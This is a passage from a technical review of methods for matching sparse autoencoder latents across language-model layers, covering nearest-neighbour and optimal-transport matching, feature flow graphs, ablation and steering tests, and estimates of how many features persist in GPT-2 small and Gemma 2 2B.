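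The result depends on the direction of the search. Forward matching looks for the most similar later latent for each earlier one, and backward matching looks for the most similar earlier latent for each later one:

$$\mathrm{next}(j) = \arg\max_k\, s_{\mathrm{dec}}(j,k), \qquad \mathrm{prev}(k) = \arg\max_j\, s_{\mathrm{dec}}(j,k)$$

Forward and backward matching can give different results. For example, the nearest predecessor of a latent for months in dates may be a general month latent whose nearest successor is a latent for months in report titles. *Analyze Feature Flow* mostly uses backward matching, which is better suited to finding where a feature came from, and links the matches across layers into flow graphs. A more general version of matching keeps the $k$ most similar latents instead of one.

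In the test between layers 14 and 15, matching each latent to its single nearest neighbour did better than all the other variants, including a permutation. The test encoded the stream at layer 14, moved each activation to its matched latent, decoded with the layer 15 dictionary and measured how much of the variance in the real layer 15 stream the result explained. The nearest neighbour did better partly because a permutation sometimes has to use a worse match when another latent already has the best one. The test covers only one pair of layers, and a good overall reconstruction can hide many bad matches among rare latents.

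### Three latents under both rules

Suppose layer 7 has three latents, one each for months, French words and chess moves. By layer 8, the month latent has split into one for months in dates and one for months in titles, the French latent has persisted, and the chess latent has vanished.

| | Months in dates | Months in titles | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| French | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
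| Chess | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

There are six possible one-to-one assignments. In the table below, each row lists the later counterparts of the three earlier latents.

| Months | French | Chess | Total similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months in dates | French | Months in titles | 1.80 |
| Months in titles | French | Months in dates | 1.65 |
| Months in dates | Months in titles | French | 0.82 |
| Months in titles | Months in dates | French | 0.67 |
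| French | Months in dates | Months in titles | 0.10 |
| French | Months in titles | Months in dates | 0.10 |

The best one-to-one assignment pairs chess with months in titles, at a similarity of only 0.05, because they are the only latents left once the French latents are paired and the month latent is matched to its other child. The month latent's split therefore looks like persistence, and the vanished chess feature seems to have turned into something unrelated. A cut-off of 0.5 would remove the false pair, but months in titles would then look like a new feature.

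Forward matching links "months" to "months in dates", "French" to "French", and "chess" to "months in dates", the last with a score of 0.10. It again misses the split of "months" into "months in dates" and "months in titles", and the two links to "months in dates" look like a merger. A cut-off on the score removes the false merger but still leaves "months in titles" without a predecessor.

Backward matching gets this example right. Both narrower month latents have the general month latent as their nearest predecessor, the French latents match, and no later latent has the chess latent as its nearest predecessor. But if two month latents merged into one instead, backward matching would find only one of the two parents, while forward matching would find both.

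Forward matching with $k = 2$ finds both children of the month latent. But because it assigns every latent two successors, it also links the French latent to the latent for months in dates, with a similarity of only 0.05, and the chess latent to both month latents. A similarity cut-off of 0.5 leaves only the correct links. In a real dictionary, the similarities are rarely so well separated, and no single $k$ suits both a latent that persists and one that splits into five.

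### Comparing latents as distributions

Matching latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors requires the two layers to share a basis. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, avoid this requirement by comparing the contexts in which latents are active. For each latent, they take the 500 tokens that activate it most strongly and weight each token in proportion to its activation. They represent every token, including those for the earlier layer's latent, by the model's activation vector at the later layer, so both latents become weighted sets of points in the same space.

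The Wasserstein distance between the clouds is the least total cost of moving the weight of one onto the other. If $w_p$ is the weight of token $p$ for latent $j$, $v_q$ the weight of token $q$ for latent $k$, and $z_p$ and $z_q$ are the vectors for those tokens, then

$$D(j,k) = \min_{\gamma \ge 0}\ \sum_{p,q} \gamma_{pq}\,\|z_p - z_q\|, \qquad \sum_q \gamma_{pq} = w_p, \quad \sum_p \gamma_{pq} = v_q$$

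where $\gamma_{pq}$ is the amount of weight that moves from $p$ to $q$. To save computation, Cao and colleagues calculate the distance only for the 25 earlier latents whose average vectors are closest to that of the later latent. They then choose the one with the smallest distance, so this is still backward nearest-neighbour matching, with a different measure of similarity.

Multiplying all of a latent's activations by a constant doesn't change its distances. Two latents can also be close without being active on the same tokens. For example, a latent for "January" in news reports could be very close to one for "January" in diaries, although they are never active together. This makes the distance less sensitive to the choice of sample, but also a looser criterion than persistence, which requires nearly the same active tokens.

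Cao and colleagues compared their method with two distances based on decoder vectors, using 100 latents in each setting. For GPT-2 they used their own TopK dictionaries for the residual stream, and for Gemma 2 2B they used dictionaries for MLP outputs. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote a description of each latent from the tokens that activate it, then judged whether the descriptions of matched latents were similar. The table gives the percentage of matches it judged similar. "Chained" means the match went through every layer in between.

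| Model and layers | Semantic transport | Decoder cosine | Cosine, chained | Scaled decoder distance | Scaled distance, chained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5 to 6 | 68.2 | 66.2 | – | 55.6 | – |
| GPT-2, 5 to 11 | 23.2 | 20.0 | 7.8 | 22.2 | 6.8 |
| GPT-2, 0 to 11 | 17.2 | 12.4 | 5.4 | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| Gemma, 12 to 13 | 58.6 | 20.4 | – | 17.2 | – |
| Gemma, 12 to 25 | 33.6 | 10.0 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 11.2 |
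| Gemma, 0 to 25 | 34.8 | 8.4 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 5.2 |

For adjacent layers of the GPT-2 residual stream, semantic transport scores 68.2% and decoder cosine 66.2%. These are practically the same, since the standard error from sampling 100 latents is about five points. Cao and colleagues give 90% intervals of about two points, but these cover only the variation between repeated ratings. Semantic transport's large gain comes from Gemma's MLP outputs, where there is less reason to expect similar decoder directions because each MLP writes a new vector and nothing carries one MLP's output directly into the next one's.

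The ratings may also favour semantic transport, since its distance and the judge's descriptions both depend on the tokens that activate a latent most strongly. When Cao and colleagues substituted the matched latents into the reconstruction, the two decoder-based distances did about as well as semantic transport. Between layers 5 and 6 of GPT-2, the reconstructions for all three methods explained 98.66% to 98.67% of the variance.

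The scaled decoder distance is a version of SAE Match that multiplies each decoder vector by the latent's smallest positive activation, much as folding does. The description of this baseline gives a distance but no assignment step, so the comparison may be weak evidence about one-to-one matching itself. In GPT-2, chaining matches through the intermediate layers reduced the share of similar matches between layers 5 and 11 from about 20% to 7% or 8%. In the Gemma comparisons that start from layer 12, chaining made little difference or helped, but the direct matches were already poor.

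In a separate test that relied on human judgement, Cao and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B all 100 sums of two single-digit numbers and recorded each latent's activation at the equals sign. This gives a 10-by-10 pattern for each latent, which can show, for instance, that it is active only when the first number is 5. Volunteers who didn't know which method had produced which match ranked semantic transport's matches well above the others. Both latents in each match came from the layer 19 MLP, so the result supports the method's ability to separate similar meanings but doesn't test it between layers.

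### Dividing one latent among several

Suvorikova and colleagues use optimal transport at a different level. Cao and colleagues move weight between tokens to compare two latents; Suvorikova and colleagues move weight between latents to compare two dictionaries. If decoder directions have length 1, a latent's energy is its average squared activation, $\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]$. Let $a_j$ be latent $j$'s share of the total energy in one dictionary and $b_k$ latent $k$'s share in the other. A transport plan $P$ is a table of nonnegative numbers whose rows add up to the $a_j$ and whose columns add up to the $b_k$. The chosen plan solves

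$$\min_P\ \sum_{j,k} c_{jk} P_{jk} + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, ab^\top), \qquad c_{jk} = 2\,(1 - \rho_{\mathrm{act}}(j,k))$$

The first term penalizes linking latents with different activations. The second, an entropy penalty of strength $\varepsilon$, spreads the plan out and makes it easier to compute. The fraction of latent $j$ that goes to latent $k$ is $P_{jk}/a_j$.

In an idealised split, one latent has activation $z$, and its children have the same activation on separate sets of tokens. If one child has 64% of the energy and the other 36%, the plan divides the parent in the same proportions. Each child's activation similarity to the parent is the square root of its share, 0.8 and 0.6 respectively, so a threshold of 0.95 would miss both. The plan can also represent absorption, where the second dictionary's general latent is inactive wherever a specific one is active, and the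 specific latent carries both contributions there. In the idealised case without the entropy penalty, the fraction of the general latent that goes to the specific one equals the fraction of its energy that has been absorbed. This interpretation holds for costs based on activations, but Suvorikova and colleagues construct a case in which costs based on causal effects reverse the plan.

The trained example uses two dictionaries for TinyStories-1M, a very small model. Each dictionary has a latent whose top tokens include "mom", "dad" and "my". On documents about families, 98.75% of the first latent goes to the second, but this accounts for only 54.76% of the second's energy. The second latent therefore covers more than the first, which a plain match would not show.

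Suvorikova and colleagues tested the method on SAEs trained with different seeds at the same location, so its performance between layers is unknown. It can still be computed between layers, because activation costs don't require a shared basis, but the energy shares could be a problem. If a feature keeps the same strength while the rest of the residual stream grows, its share falls, and the transport plan must send some of its old share to other latents even though the feature has persisted perfectly.

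Features that disappear cause a similar problem. In the earlier example, suppose the months, French and chess features hold 50%, 30% and 20% of the energy at layer 7. If the chess feature vanishes and the others keep their energy, the shares at layer 8 are 40% for months in dates, 22.5% for months in titles and 37.5% for French. With the similarities in the table and no entropy penalty, the optimal transport plan is as follows.

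| | Months in dates | Months in titles | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 40% | 10% | 0 |
| French | 0 | 0 | 30% |
| Chess | 0 | 12.5% | 7.5% |

All of the chess latent's share must be assigned, so it goes to the latents for months in titles and for French. This also distorts the month latent's split between its children, which becomes 80 to 20 instead of 64 to 36 because chess fills part of the share for months in titles. Suvorikova and colleagues prove more generally that when corresponding groups of latents have unequal shares, some transport between unrelated groups is unavoidable. They also describe unbalanced transport, which replaces the fixed row and column totals with penalties for missing them. It could leave most of the chess latent unmatched, but it requires choosing two more settings.

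### Outcomes each rule cannot express

Without a cut-off, every rule excludes some outcomes in advance.

| Rule | Cannot express | Typical false result |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one assignment | Splitting, merging, disappearance, appearance | A vanished latent paired with a spare child |
| Forward nearest neighbour | Splitting, disappearance | A spare child that looks new |
| Backward nearest neighbour, including semantic transport | Merging, appearance | A merged parent that looks as if it vanished |
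| Top $k$ forward, with $k$ above 1 | Persistence as a single link, disappearance | Weak extra links that look like splits |
| Balanced energy transport | Disappearance, appearance | A vanished latent spread over unrelated ones |

Adding a similarity cut-off to any of these rules allows features to disappear or appear between layers. The number that do depends on the cut-off as well as the model. A cut-off can't restore the links that one-to-one assignment or matching to a single nearest neighbour leaves out.

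None of these matching rules, when applied only to adjacent layers, can detect a feature that returns after a gap. If a latent for months is present at layers 7 and 10 but missing in between, a chain of adjacent-layer matches either breaks at layer 8 or passes through unrelated latents. Finding the return requires comparing layers 7 and 10 directly, but decoder cosine similarities are less reliable over that distance because the basis drifts.

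## Feature flow graphs and tests of whether their links are causal

A flow graph joins matches between adjacent layers into paths for tracing a latent through the whole model. In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev and colleagues built such graphs for Gemma 2 2B, using Gemma Scope dictionaries with 16K latents for the residual stream and the MLP outputs. They had to train their own attention dictionaries because Gemma Scope's take 2,048-dimensional inputs, while the residual stream has 2,304 dimensions.

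### Building a path

Laptev and colleagues start from a latent at one layer and compute the cosine similarity between its decoder vector and that of every latent in three dictionaries, one each for the residual stream entering the layer, the attention output and the MLP output. The best match in the incoming stream becomes the next step on the path, and the search repeats from there down to layer 0. A forward search extends the path to the last layer. MLP and attention latents join the path as side branches if their cosine similarity exceeds a threshold.

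High cosines at every link don't prove that a feature stayed the same along a path, because the turns can add up. A cosine of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees, so if each link turned the direction the same way, a latent four links away could be perpendicular to the first. If the turns were unrelated, the cosines would multiply, and 24 links of 0.9 would leave a cosine of about 0.08 between the two ends. The best match among 16,384 random directions would have about the same cosine by chance. Some of the turning may come from the drifting basis, so a low cosine between the ends doesn't prove that the feature changed.

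Another drawback of backward matching is that each latent has only one nearest predecessor, so two paths that meet at one layer are identical at every earlier layer. Many later latents with little else in common may therefore share the early part of a path.

### The path of a particle-physics latent

According to Neuronpedia, latent 14548 at layer 24 responds to particle physics and the parameters of the Standard Model. The table shows part of its path, with shortened explanations. The last column lists the MLP latents that passed a cut-off of 0.25.

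| Layer | Residual latent | Explanation | Matching MLP latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14403 | Neglect or care in families | Punctuation |
| 4 | 11935 | Particle physics | – |
| 5 | 14558 | Mathematical notation or data | – |
| 6 | 2452 | Detection of dark matter | – |
| 7 | 16335 | Particle-physics measurements | Datasets and classification |
| 11 | 7614 | W and Z bosons | – |
| 17 | 8130 | Gauge bosons | Gauge theories |
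| 19 | 15694 | Particle-physics measurements | – |
| 20 | 12523 | The Standard Model | Quantum mechanics |
| 24 | 14548 | Standard Model parameters | Theoretical physics |
| 25 | 1646 | Measurements and the Standard Model | – |

The link between layers 6 and 7 has a cosine of only 0.30. The layer 7 latent has a cosine of 0.82 with an MLP latent, so block 7 probably wrote most of this direction. The earlier part of the path is therefore poor evidence about the feature's history, even though the layer 4 latent also has an explanation about particle physics. The MLP match is uncertain too, since its explanation mentions datasets but not physics.

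From layer 7 onwards, the automatic explanations seem to shift from measurements to theory, but much of this shift could come from their wording. Gauge bosons appear at layer 17 and the Standard Model at layer 20, but the W and Z bosons at layer 11 are also gauge bosons, and measurements return at layers 19 and 25.

### The full graph for GPT-2 small

Balcells and colleagues turned each of their four activation measures into a graph, with the 294,912 latents of the res-jb dictionaries as nodes and the scores between adjacent layers as links. The scores take up about 100 GB, and the team set any below 0.1 to zero. Their graph browser shows only part of a graph at a time, either the latents active on the last token of a prompt or a single community, which is a group of latents with unusually strong links to one another.

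They found the communities with two standard algorithms, Louvain and Leiden, which can search for a division of the graph with high modularity:

$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{u,v}\left(A_{uv} - \frac{k_u k_v}{2m}\right)\delta(c_u, c_v)$$

Here $A_{uv}$ is the weight of the link between latents $u$ and $v$, $k_u$ is the total weight of $u$'s links, and $m$ is the total weight of all links. The factor $\delta(c_u, c_v)$ is 1 if both latents are in the same community and 0 otherwise. The subtracted term is the expected weight between $u$ and $v$ if links were placed at random, so $Q$ is high when communities contain more link weight than chance would produce. Louvain moves single nodes between communities as long as $Q$ rises, then treats each community as one node and repeats the process. Leiden adds a step that keeps every community well connected.

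This random baseline doesn't fit the graph perfectly, because it allows links between latents in the same layer, which the graph doesn't have. Balcells and colleagues suggest trying algorithms made for layered graphs, or penalising communities that contain many latents from one layer.

The simplest communities are chains with one latent per layer. One chain, for the word "panic", runs from layer 0 to layer 5, with Pearson correlations of 0.97, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.98 between successive latents. Correlations combine in the same way as cosines, so the correlation between the first and last latents must be at least 0.64. It is about 0.92 if the deviations at each link are unrelated. Five links at 0.95, the threshold for a match, would not guarantee a positive correlation between the first and last latents.

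Other communities have several latents in each layer. In some, the latents share a subject, such as the programming language C++, but one community contains latents for two names, "Allen" and "Adams". The communities also depend on the similarity measure, the cut-off for links and whether the algorithm uses link weights, so they are better suited to finding related latents than to counting features.

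### Removing one latent at a time

*Analyzing how SAE features evolve across a forward pass*, a short summary of the same project, describes the links as purely statistical. Two latents can be active together because the first helps to produce the second, or because both respond separately to something earlier in the text. To distinguish these cases, one can remove the first latent and check whether the second's activation changes.

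Balcells and colleagues set one latent to zero, decoded the remaining latents and added back the original reconstruction error. This is the same as subtracting $f_j d_j$ from the residual stream, so the dictionary's errors don't affect the result. They then measured the change in a latent at the next layer. For each similarity measure, they divided the scores into ten equal ranges and drew ten random pairs from each range at each of the 11 layer transitions, for a total of 1,100 pairs.

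The average effect rose with similarity for all four measures, though least clearly for Jaccard similarity. But the relation was weak, and some highly correlated pairs showed little causal effect. Balcells and colleagues point out that the test could miss a real cause when either of two latents at layer 7 can activate the same latent at layer 8, because removing one leaves the other to activate it. The effect sizes are also hard to compare because they are raw changes in activation, and some latents have much larger activations than others.

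A positive result can also mean less than it seems. Let $b(x)$ be everything the next block adds to the stream, and $e_k$ the encoder weights of the later latent. Removing latent $j$ changes the later latent's value, before its activation function, by

$$-f_j\,(e_k \cdot d_j) + e_k \cdot \big[b(x - f_j d_j) - b(x)\big]$$

The first term would be there even if the block ignored latent $j$, because the residual stream carries $f_j d_j$ forward and the later encoder reads it. For a persistent feature, ablation therefore mainly confirms that the direction survives and that the next dictionary still detects it. Only the second term measures whether the block uses the latent in its computation.

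### Switching off the later latent

Laptev and colleagues tested whether removing a matched predecessor switches the later latent off. They took 35 web texts, chose five random tokens from each, and sampled up to 25 active latents per token at layers 6, 12 and 18, or 13,106 latents in total. They looked for each latent's predecessors in four ways: the nearest neighbour by decoder cosine, all five nearest neighbours, a random one of those five, and the one-to-one match from a permutation. If a predecessor was active on the token, they removed its contribution at that token only.

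Removing the nearest neighbour switched off the later latent much more often than removing one chosen at random from the five nearest. This is a demanding comparison, because the random choice is itself the nearest neighbour one time in five. Success rates ranged from roughly 30% to 70% across the methods and types of predecessor. These rates exclude latents for which the method found no active predecessor.

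If a latent had active matched predecessors in both the residual stream and a module (attention or MLP), switching it off usually required removing all of them. Even then it sometimes stayed active, and in many cases this was about as likely as switching off. Laptev and colleagues take this as a sign that their matching misses some causes, such as other latents or information that attention brings from other tokens.

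The procedure was also somewhat noisy. After an MLP predecessor was removed, an attention predecessor in the same layer occasionally became active. Removing part of the MLP's output should not affect the attention output in the same layer, because attention comes before the MLP in each layer of this model. Laptev and colleagues regard these cases as sporadic.

### Steering with latents from several layers

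Flow graphs can also supply latents for steering, which means changing a model's activations during generation to influence its text. In one experiment, Laptev and colleagues tried to keep Gemma 2 2B from writing about scientific concepts after a prompt about the biggest problem in theoretical physics. They started with ten latents, including 14548 at layer 24, and collected related ones from their flow graphs. They multiplied each chosen latent's contribution by a coefficient $r$ between 0 and −64, where 0 removes the contribution and a negative value pushes the stream in the opposite direction.

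GPT-4o mini rated each text for coherence and the presence of the topic. The combined score was (1 − topic) × coherence, with both ratings rescaled to between 0 and 1. The best scores were roughly between 0.5 and 0.7. Using latents from the flow graphs did better than using only the original ten, and changing them at all layers up to a given one did better than changing them at a single layer. The results also depended less on the choice of $r$. When steering at a single layer, stronger coefficients worked best at earlier layers.

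In a second experiment, Laptev and colleagues tried to make the model write about four topics: anger, mental health, weddings and religion. They began with one latent for each topic at layer 12 and followed its path until the cosine between residual latents fell below 0.5. Steering at several layers usually strengthened the topic but could make the text less coherent. When they steered at a single layer, layer 12 was not always the best choice. In a smaller test with research methods as the topic, the best layer was 5, although all ten starting latents came from layer 12 or later. They caution that they had not tuned the settings properly for that test.

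These results show that flow graphs can find useful latents for steering, but they are weak evidence that the links are causal. Steering at several layers changes more latents than steering at one, and the experiments did not test steering the same number of latents on the same topic chosen without a flow graph. Each latent could also affect the text directly, without causing the next one on the path.

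### When two latents act together

In all these graphs, each link connects two latents, but a block may produce a feature only when two others are present. Droste and colleagues therefore searched for triples: a state latent $s$ active in the stream entering a layer, an update latent $u$ active in that layer's MLP output, and a target latent $t$ active in the stream leaving the layer. The result is a transition atlas, a ranked list of triples $s + u \to t$.

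For the transition from layer 7 to layer 8 of Pythia-160M, they trained three TopK dictionaries with 33,024 latents each and $K = 100$. They ran 20 million tokens through the model and kept the 64 strongest latents per token. To find targets that the MLP affects, they encoded the outgoing stream twice with the same dictionary, once as it was and once without the MLP output $m$:

$$\Delta z_t = E_t(x) - E_t(x - m)$$

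where $E_t$ gives the activation of the target latent. On each token they kept only the triples with the largest values of $|z_s\, z_u\, \Delta z_t|$, where $z_s$ and $z_u$ are the activations of the state and update latents. They then scored these triples by

$$I(s,u,t) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_t \mid s,u] - \mathbb{E}[z_t \mid s] - \mathbb{E}[z_t \mid u] + \mathbb{E}[z_t]}{\mathrm{std}(z_t) + \epsilon}$$

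The conditions mean that the named latents are active, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the target's activation has a standard deviation of 1 and averages 0.2 overall, 0.5 when the state latent is active, 0.7 when the update latent is active and 4 when both are. The interaction score is then $4 - 0.5 - 0.7 + 0.2 = 3$. The score would be 0 if the two latents were independent and their effects added up. But if they tend to be active together, it can differ from 0 even without a joint effect. Droste and colleagues therefore ran an ablation test after scoring the triples and removing those that occurred too rarely.

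On tokens where both latents are active, they removed the update latent's contribution from the MLP output and encoded the stream again. If $\tilde z_t$ is the target's new activation, the effect is

$$A_z = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_t \mid s,u] - \mathbb{E}[\tilde z_t \mid s,u]}{\mathrm{std}(z_t) + \epsilon}$$

A transition counted as strong if $|A_z| \ge 2$. A small change in activation can meet this threshold because latents are rarely active. With 100 of 33,024 latents active at a time, the average latent is active on about 0.3% of tokens. If such a latent always has the same strength when active, its standard deviation over all tokens is about 5.5% of that strength, so a change of about 11% of that strength is enough.

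| | Pythia-160M, layers 7 to 8 | Gemma-3-4B, layers 21 to 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Triples before filtering | 199,004,232 | 146,283,098 |
| Triples after filtering | 262,735 | 231,198 |
| Tested by ablation | 262,735 | 30,000 |
| Strong transitions | 38,125 | 12,139 |
| Strong, with both cosines below 0.7 | 33,550 (88.0%) | 6,506 (53.6%) |
| Strong, with both cosines below 0.4 | 23,677 (62.1%) | 2,291 (18.9%) |

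The two cosines compare the target's decoder direction with those of the state latent and the update latent. In Pythia, 70.2% of triples with an update-target cosine of at least 0.7 had a strong effect, compared with 14.5% of all triples tested. But these triples accounted for only 2,254 of the 38,125 strong transitions. Cosine matching therefore finds links that are often causal, but it misses most causal links.

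A cosine threshold misses joint effects because it treats each pair separately. For example, the target's encoder might add 1 when a state latent is active and another 1 when an update latent is active.

| Active latents | Sum | Target with threshold 1.5 | Target with threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Update only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The target needs both latents to be active if its threshold is 1.5, but only one if its threshold is 0.5. The decoder cosines are the same in either case. If both cosines are 0.6, a cut-off of 0.7 removes both links, and a cut-off below 0.6 keeps them without showing whether the target needs one latent or two.

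However, some of the 88.0% may not be joint effects. The ablation changes the MLP output just before the target's encoder reads the stream, so the target's value before its activation function changes by exactly $-z_u\,(e_t \cdot d_u)$, where $e_t$ is the target's encoder direction. Decoder cosine ignores $e_t$, so it can miss a simple effect of one latent on another when the target's encoder and decoder directions differ. The magnitude test also includes updates that suppress their target. Their cosines can be strongly negative, which would predict the effect but still counts as below 0.7. The same update and target can also appear with many different state latents, so the number of separate effects may be much smaller than 38,125.

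Establishing a joint effect requires showing that removing the update latent matters more when the state latent is present than when it is absent. Droste and colleagues instead removed the state latent and measured the update latent. Of the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs, 3,765 (91.9%) had at least ten active tokens and an effect of at least 2, and the median effect was 40.6. This is good evidence that the MLP's output depends on the state latents, but it is also compatible with a simple chain in which the state latent causes the update latent, which then causes the target.

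The Gemma-3-4B results, which use the public Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, are weaker. Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 triples with the highest interaction scores, so they don't know how many strong transitions the other 201,198 contain. Of the strong transitions they found, 68.2% are also among the 30,000 triples with the highest update-target cosines, but only 13.8% are among the 30,000 with the highest state-target cosines. Decoder directions were therefore a much better guide in Gemma, as long as one compared the target with the MLP output as well as the previous residual stream.

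Droste and colleagues acknowledge that their best evidence comes from one pair of layers and from dictionaries they trained themselves. They don't know how much the results depend on the model's size, the layer, the type of SAE or the rules for discarding candidates. They also describe the atlas as selective, with many possible transitions left out. It covers only updates from the MLP, so it cannot show when attention supplies one of the causes.

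## How many features continue almost unchanged

Estimates of how many latents in a model's later layers have a match in the next layer range from about 20% to more than 95%. The low estimate is for GPT-2 small and the high one is for Gemma 2 2B, but they also use very different criteria for a match.

### Nearly identical activations in GPT-2 small

Using a Pearson correlation threshold of 0.95, Balcells and colleagues found that more than half of the latents in GPT-2 small appear or disappear at each layer. The share rises to 80% in the later layers.

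Latents that pass through to the next layer can be very stable, as in the "panic" chain. The table lists their correlations alongside shortened explanations.

| Layer | Latent | Explanation | Correlation with next latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21891 | Panic and anxiety | 0.97 |
| 1 | 19235 | Intense fear or alarm | 0.99 |
| 2 | 20272 | The word "panic" | 0.99 |
| 3 | 18762 | Fear or distress | 0.99 |
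| 4 | 17895 | Urgency or crisis | 0.98 |
| 5 | 21017 | The concept of panic | 0.96 |

The correlations show that the feature's activations hardly changed, although the explanations alone might suggest that the feature broadened at layer 3 and turned from fear to urgency at layer 4.

A threshold of 0.95 is strict. If a rarely active latent always has the same strength when active, and its successor is identical except that it is inactive on some of those tokens, their correlation is about the square root of the share of tokens that the successor keeps. Keeping 90% gives 0.949, so a latent that loses a tenth of its tokens counts as having disappeared. A layer 8 latent for long number sequences has a correlation of 0.82 with a layer 9 latent for phone numbers, which looks more like narrowing than disappearance. But a much lower threshold would let in doubtful pairs, such as a latent for the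 surname "Mul" and one for the city of Varanasi, which have a correlation of 0.71.

Balcells and colleagues also varied the threshold. At 1, almost no latents pass through. At 0.2 or below, many latents have more than ten matches each, too many for a match to indicate that a feature has persisted.

They suggest that the model builds up features in early layers for later use and then drops them. But the later dictionaries reconstruct the residual stream less well, which could lower the correlations without any change in the model. Dead latents can't explain the rise to 80%, because the res-jb dictionaries have them mainly in the early layers.

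### The break between layers 0 and 1

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares decoder directions instead, using the same GPT-2 dictionaries and those of Gemma Scope. It counts a latent as transformed if its decoder cosine with every latent at the next layer is below 0.3.

| Transition | Transformed in GPT-2 small | Transformed in Gemma 2 2B |
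|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 to 1 | 86.8% | 82.8% |
| Layer 1 to 2 | 16.0% | 51.9% |
| Later layers | – | Under 5% |

A cosine of 0.3 corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees, so the last figure means only that almost every latent has a successor within 73 degrees. This is a much weaker condition than persistence.

Cho and colleagues report 60% to 70% "persistence" for the later layers of GPT-2. If persistence meant the share of latents that are not transformed, 30% to 40% would be transformed, about twice the share between layers 1 and 2. That would fit poorly with their account of a sharp break followed by stability, so the persistence and transformation percentages may not be comparable.

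"Persistence" can also refer to a Z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a latent's similarity to the next layer exceeds that of random pairs. Between layers 0 and 1, latents that respond to a single word and its variants have a score of 10.7, compared with 4.0 for other latents. Both scores are well above chance, but the similarity itself could still be low. Some pairs at later layers score above 50, and since a cosine cannot exceed 1, one standard deviation there must be less than 0.02. If the same baseline applies between layers 0 and 1, a score of 10.7 means a cosine at most about 0.2 above chance. The pairs above 50 are better candidates for persistence. They include latents for names such as "Cruz" and "Scott" at layers 5 and 6, and the written explanations of the two latents in each pair are much more alike than in low-scoring pairs.

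Cho and colleagues also compared the 50 main directions of each dictionary with those of the next. Their alignment score is 1 if the two sets span the same subspace and 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular. In GPT-2 it rises from 0.26 between layers 0 and 1 to about 0.95 in the next few transitions. Two random subspaces of this size would score about 0.22, so the first value is close to chance. In Gemma, where chance is about 0.12, the score starts at 0.23, stays between 0.34 and 0.42 for the next four transitions, and averages 0.51 after that. By this measure Gemma changes gradually.

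They attribute the break to layer 0 encoding each token's identity before attention brings in information from other positions. This fits GPT-2, where the layer 0 dictionary reads the stream before the first block. It fits Gemma less well, because Gemma Scope's layer 0 is the stream leaving the first block, after attention has acted once.

In GPT-2, a feature's direction can change between layers while its activations stay nearly the same. The activations of the two "panic" latents at layers 0 and 1 have a correlation of 0.97, and those of two latents for the string "ria" have a correlation of 0.99. The first block may write a word's identity along a new direction, so that the same tokens activate the new latent but the decoder cosine is low. If so, many of the 86.8% could be features that persist in a new direction.

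### Similar meanings in Gemma 2 2B

Balagansky and colleagues followed matched latents from layers 10, 12 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B and found that the latents' explanations stayed similar for about five layers. This finding uses average ratings on a three-point scale, so it doesn't give the share of latents that survived. An average of 2 could come from pairs that are all "maybe the same" or from equal numbers of "same" and "different". Only five layers follow layer 20, so the similarity from there might have lasted longer in a deeper model.

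*Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* also points to more continuity in Gemma's later layers. For each active latent in four kinds of text, Laptev and colleagues checked whether its nearest matches in the previous residual stream, the MLP output and the attention output were active on the same token. In layers 0 to 5, many latents had no active match. The mix of these outcomes was fairly steady in layers 6 to 15. From about layer 16, a growing share of latents had an active match only in the previous residual stream, as expected of features that the layer passes on.

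### Why the rates disagree

| Study | Model | Criterion | Latents that continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balcells and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Correlation of at least 0.95 | Under half, falling to about 20% |
| Cho and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Decoder cosine of at least 0.3 | 13% from layer 0 to 1, then 84% from layer 1 to 2 |
| Cho and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Decoder cosine of at least 0.3 | 17%, then 48%, later over 95% |
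| Balagansky and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Similar explanations | No share given; similarity lasts about five layers |

The two sets of GPT-2 results come from the same dictionaries, so most of the difference must come from the matching criteria. A latent can easily have a successor whose direction is within 73 degrees of its own, even though their activations correlate at only 0.8. Between layers 0 and 1, some latents seem to keep their activations but perhaps not their directions.

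The studies also count latents differently. Balcells and colleagues count every latent in the dictionary once, while Laptev and colleagues count a latent each time it becomes active in text, which gives common latents more weight. If common latents persist more often than rare ones, the second method will show more continuity in the same model.

Multiplying a per-layer rate doesn't give a lifetime either, because the chance of continuing differs between latents. If every latent had the same 20% chance of continuing at each layer, only about one in 3,000 would last five layers, yet the "panic" feature lasts longer than that. Model depth also matters, because five of Gemma's 26 layers are about a fifth of the model, which is little more than two layers in GPT-2 small.

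Differences in sparsity lower the match rate even when the model's features stay the same. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared dictionaries from the same layer that had equal width but kept different numbers of latents active. Only 76% of latents had a counterpart with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 at a width of 512, 72% at 4,096 and 50% at 32,768. In the Gemma Scope dictionaries that Balagansky and colleagues used, L0 drops from 141 at layer 2 to 59 at layer 3, then rises to 125 at layer 4. When they chose dictionaries with more similar L0, the matched latents explained more of the variance in the next layer. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that two seeds also produce different latents from the same data, so the match rate would be below 100% even if nothing changed between layers.

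### Skipping a layer

Balagansky and colleagues also tested their matches by using them to replace a layer. They transferred the activations at layer $l$ to the dictionary of layer $l+1$, much as Laptev and colleagues did between layers 14 and 15, and let the model continue from the resulting reconstruction. From layer 10 on, this made the model's predictions only slightly worse. They took this as evidence that the matched latents have similar meanings.

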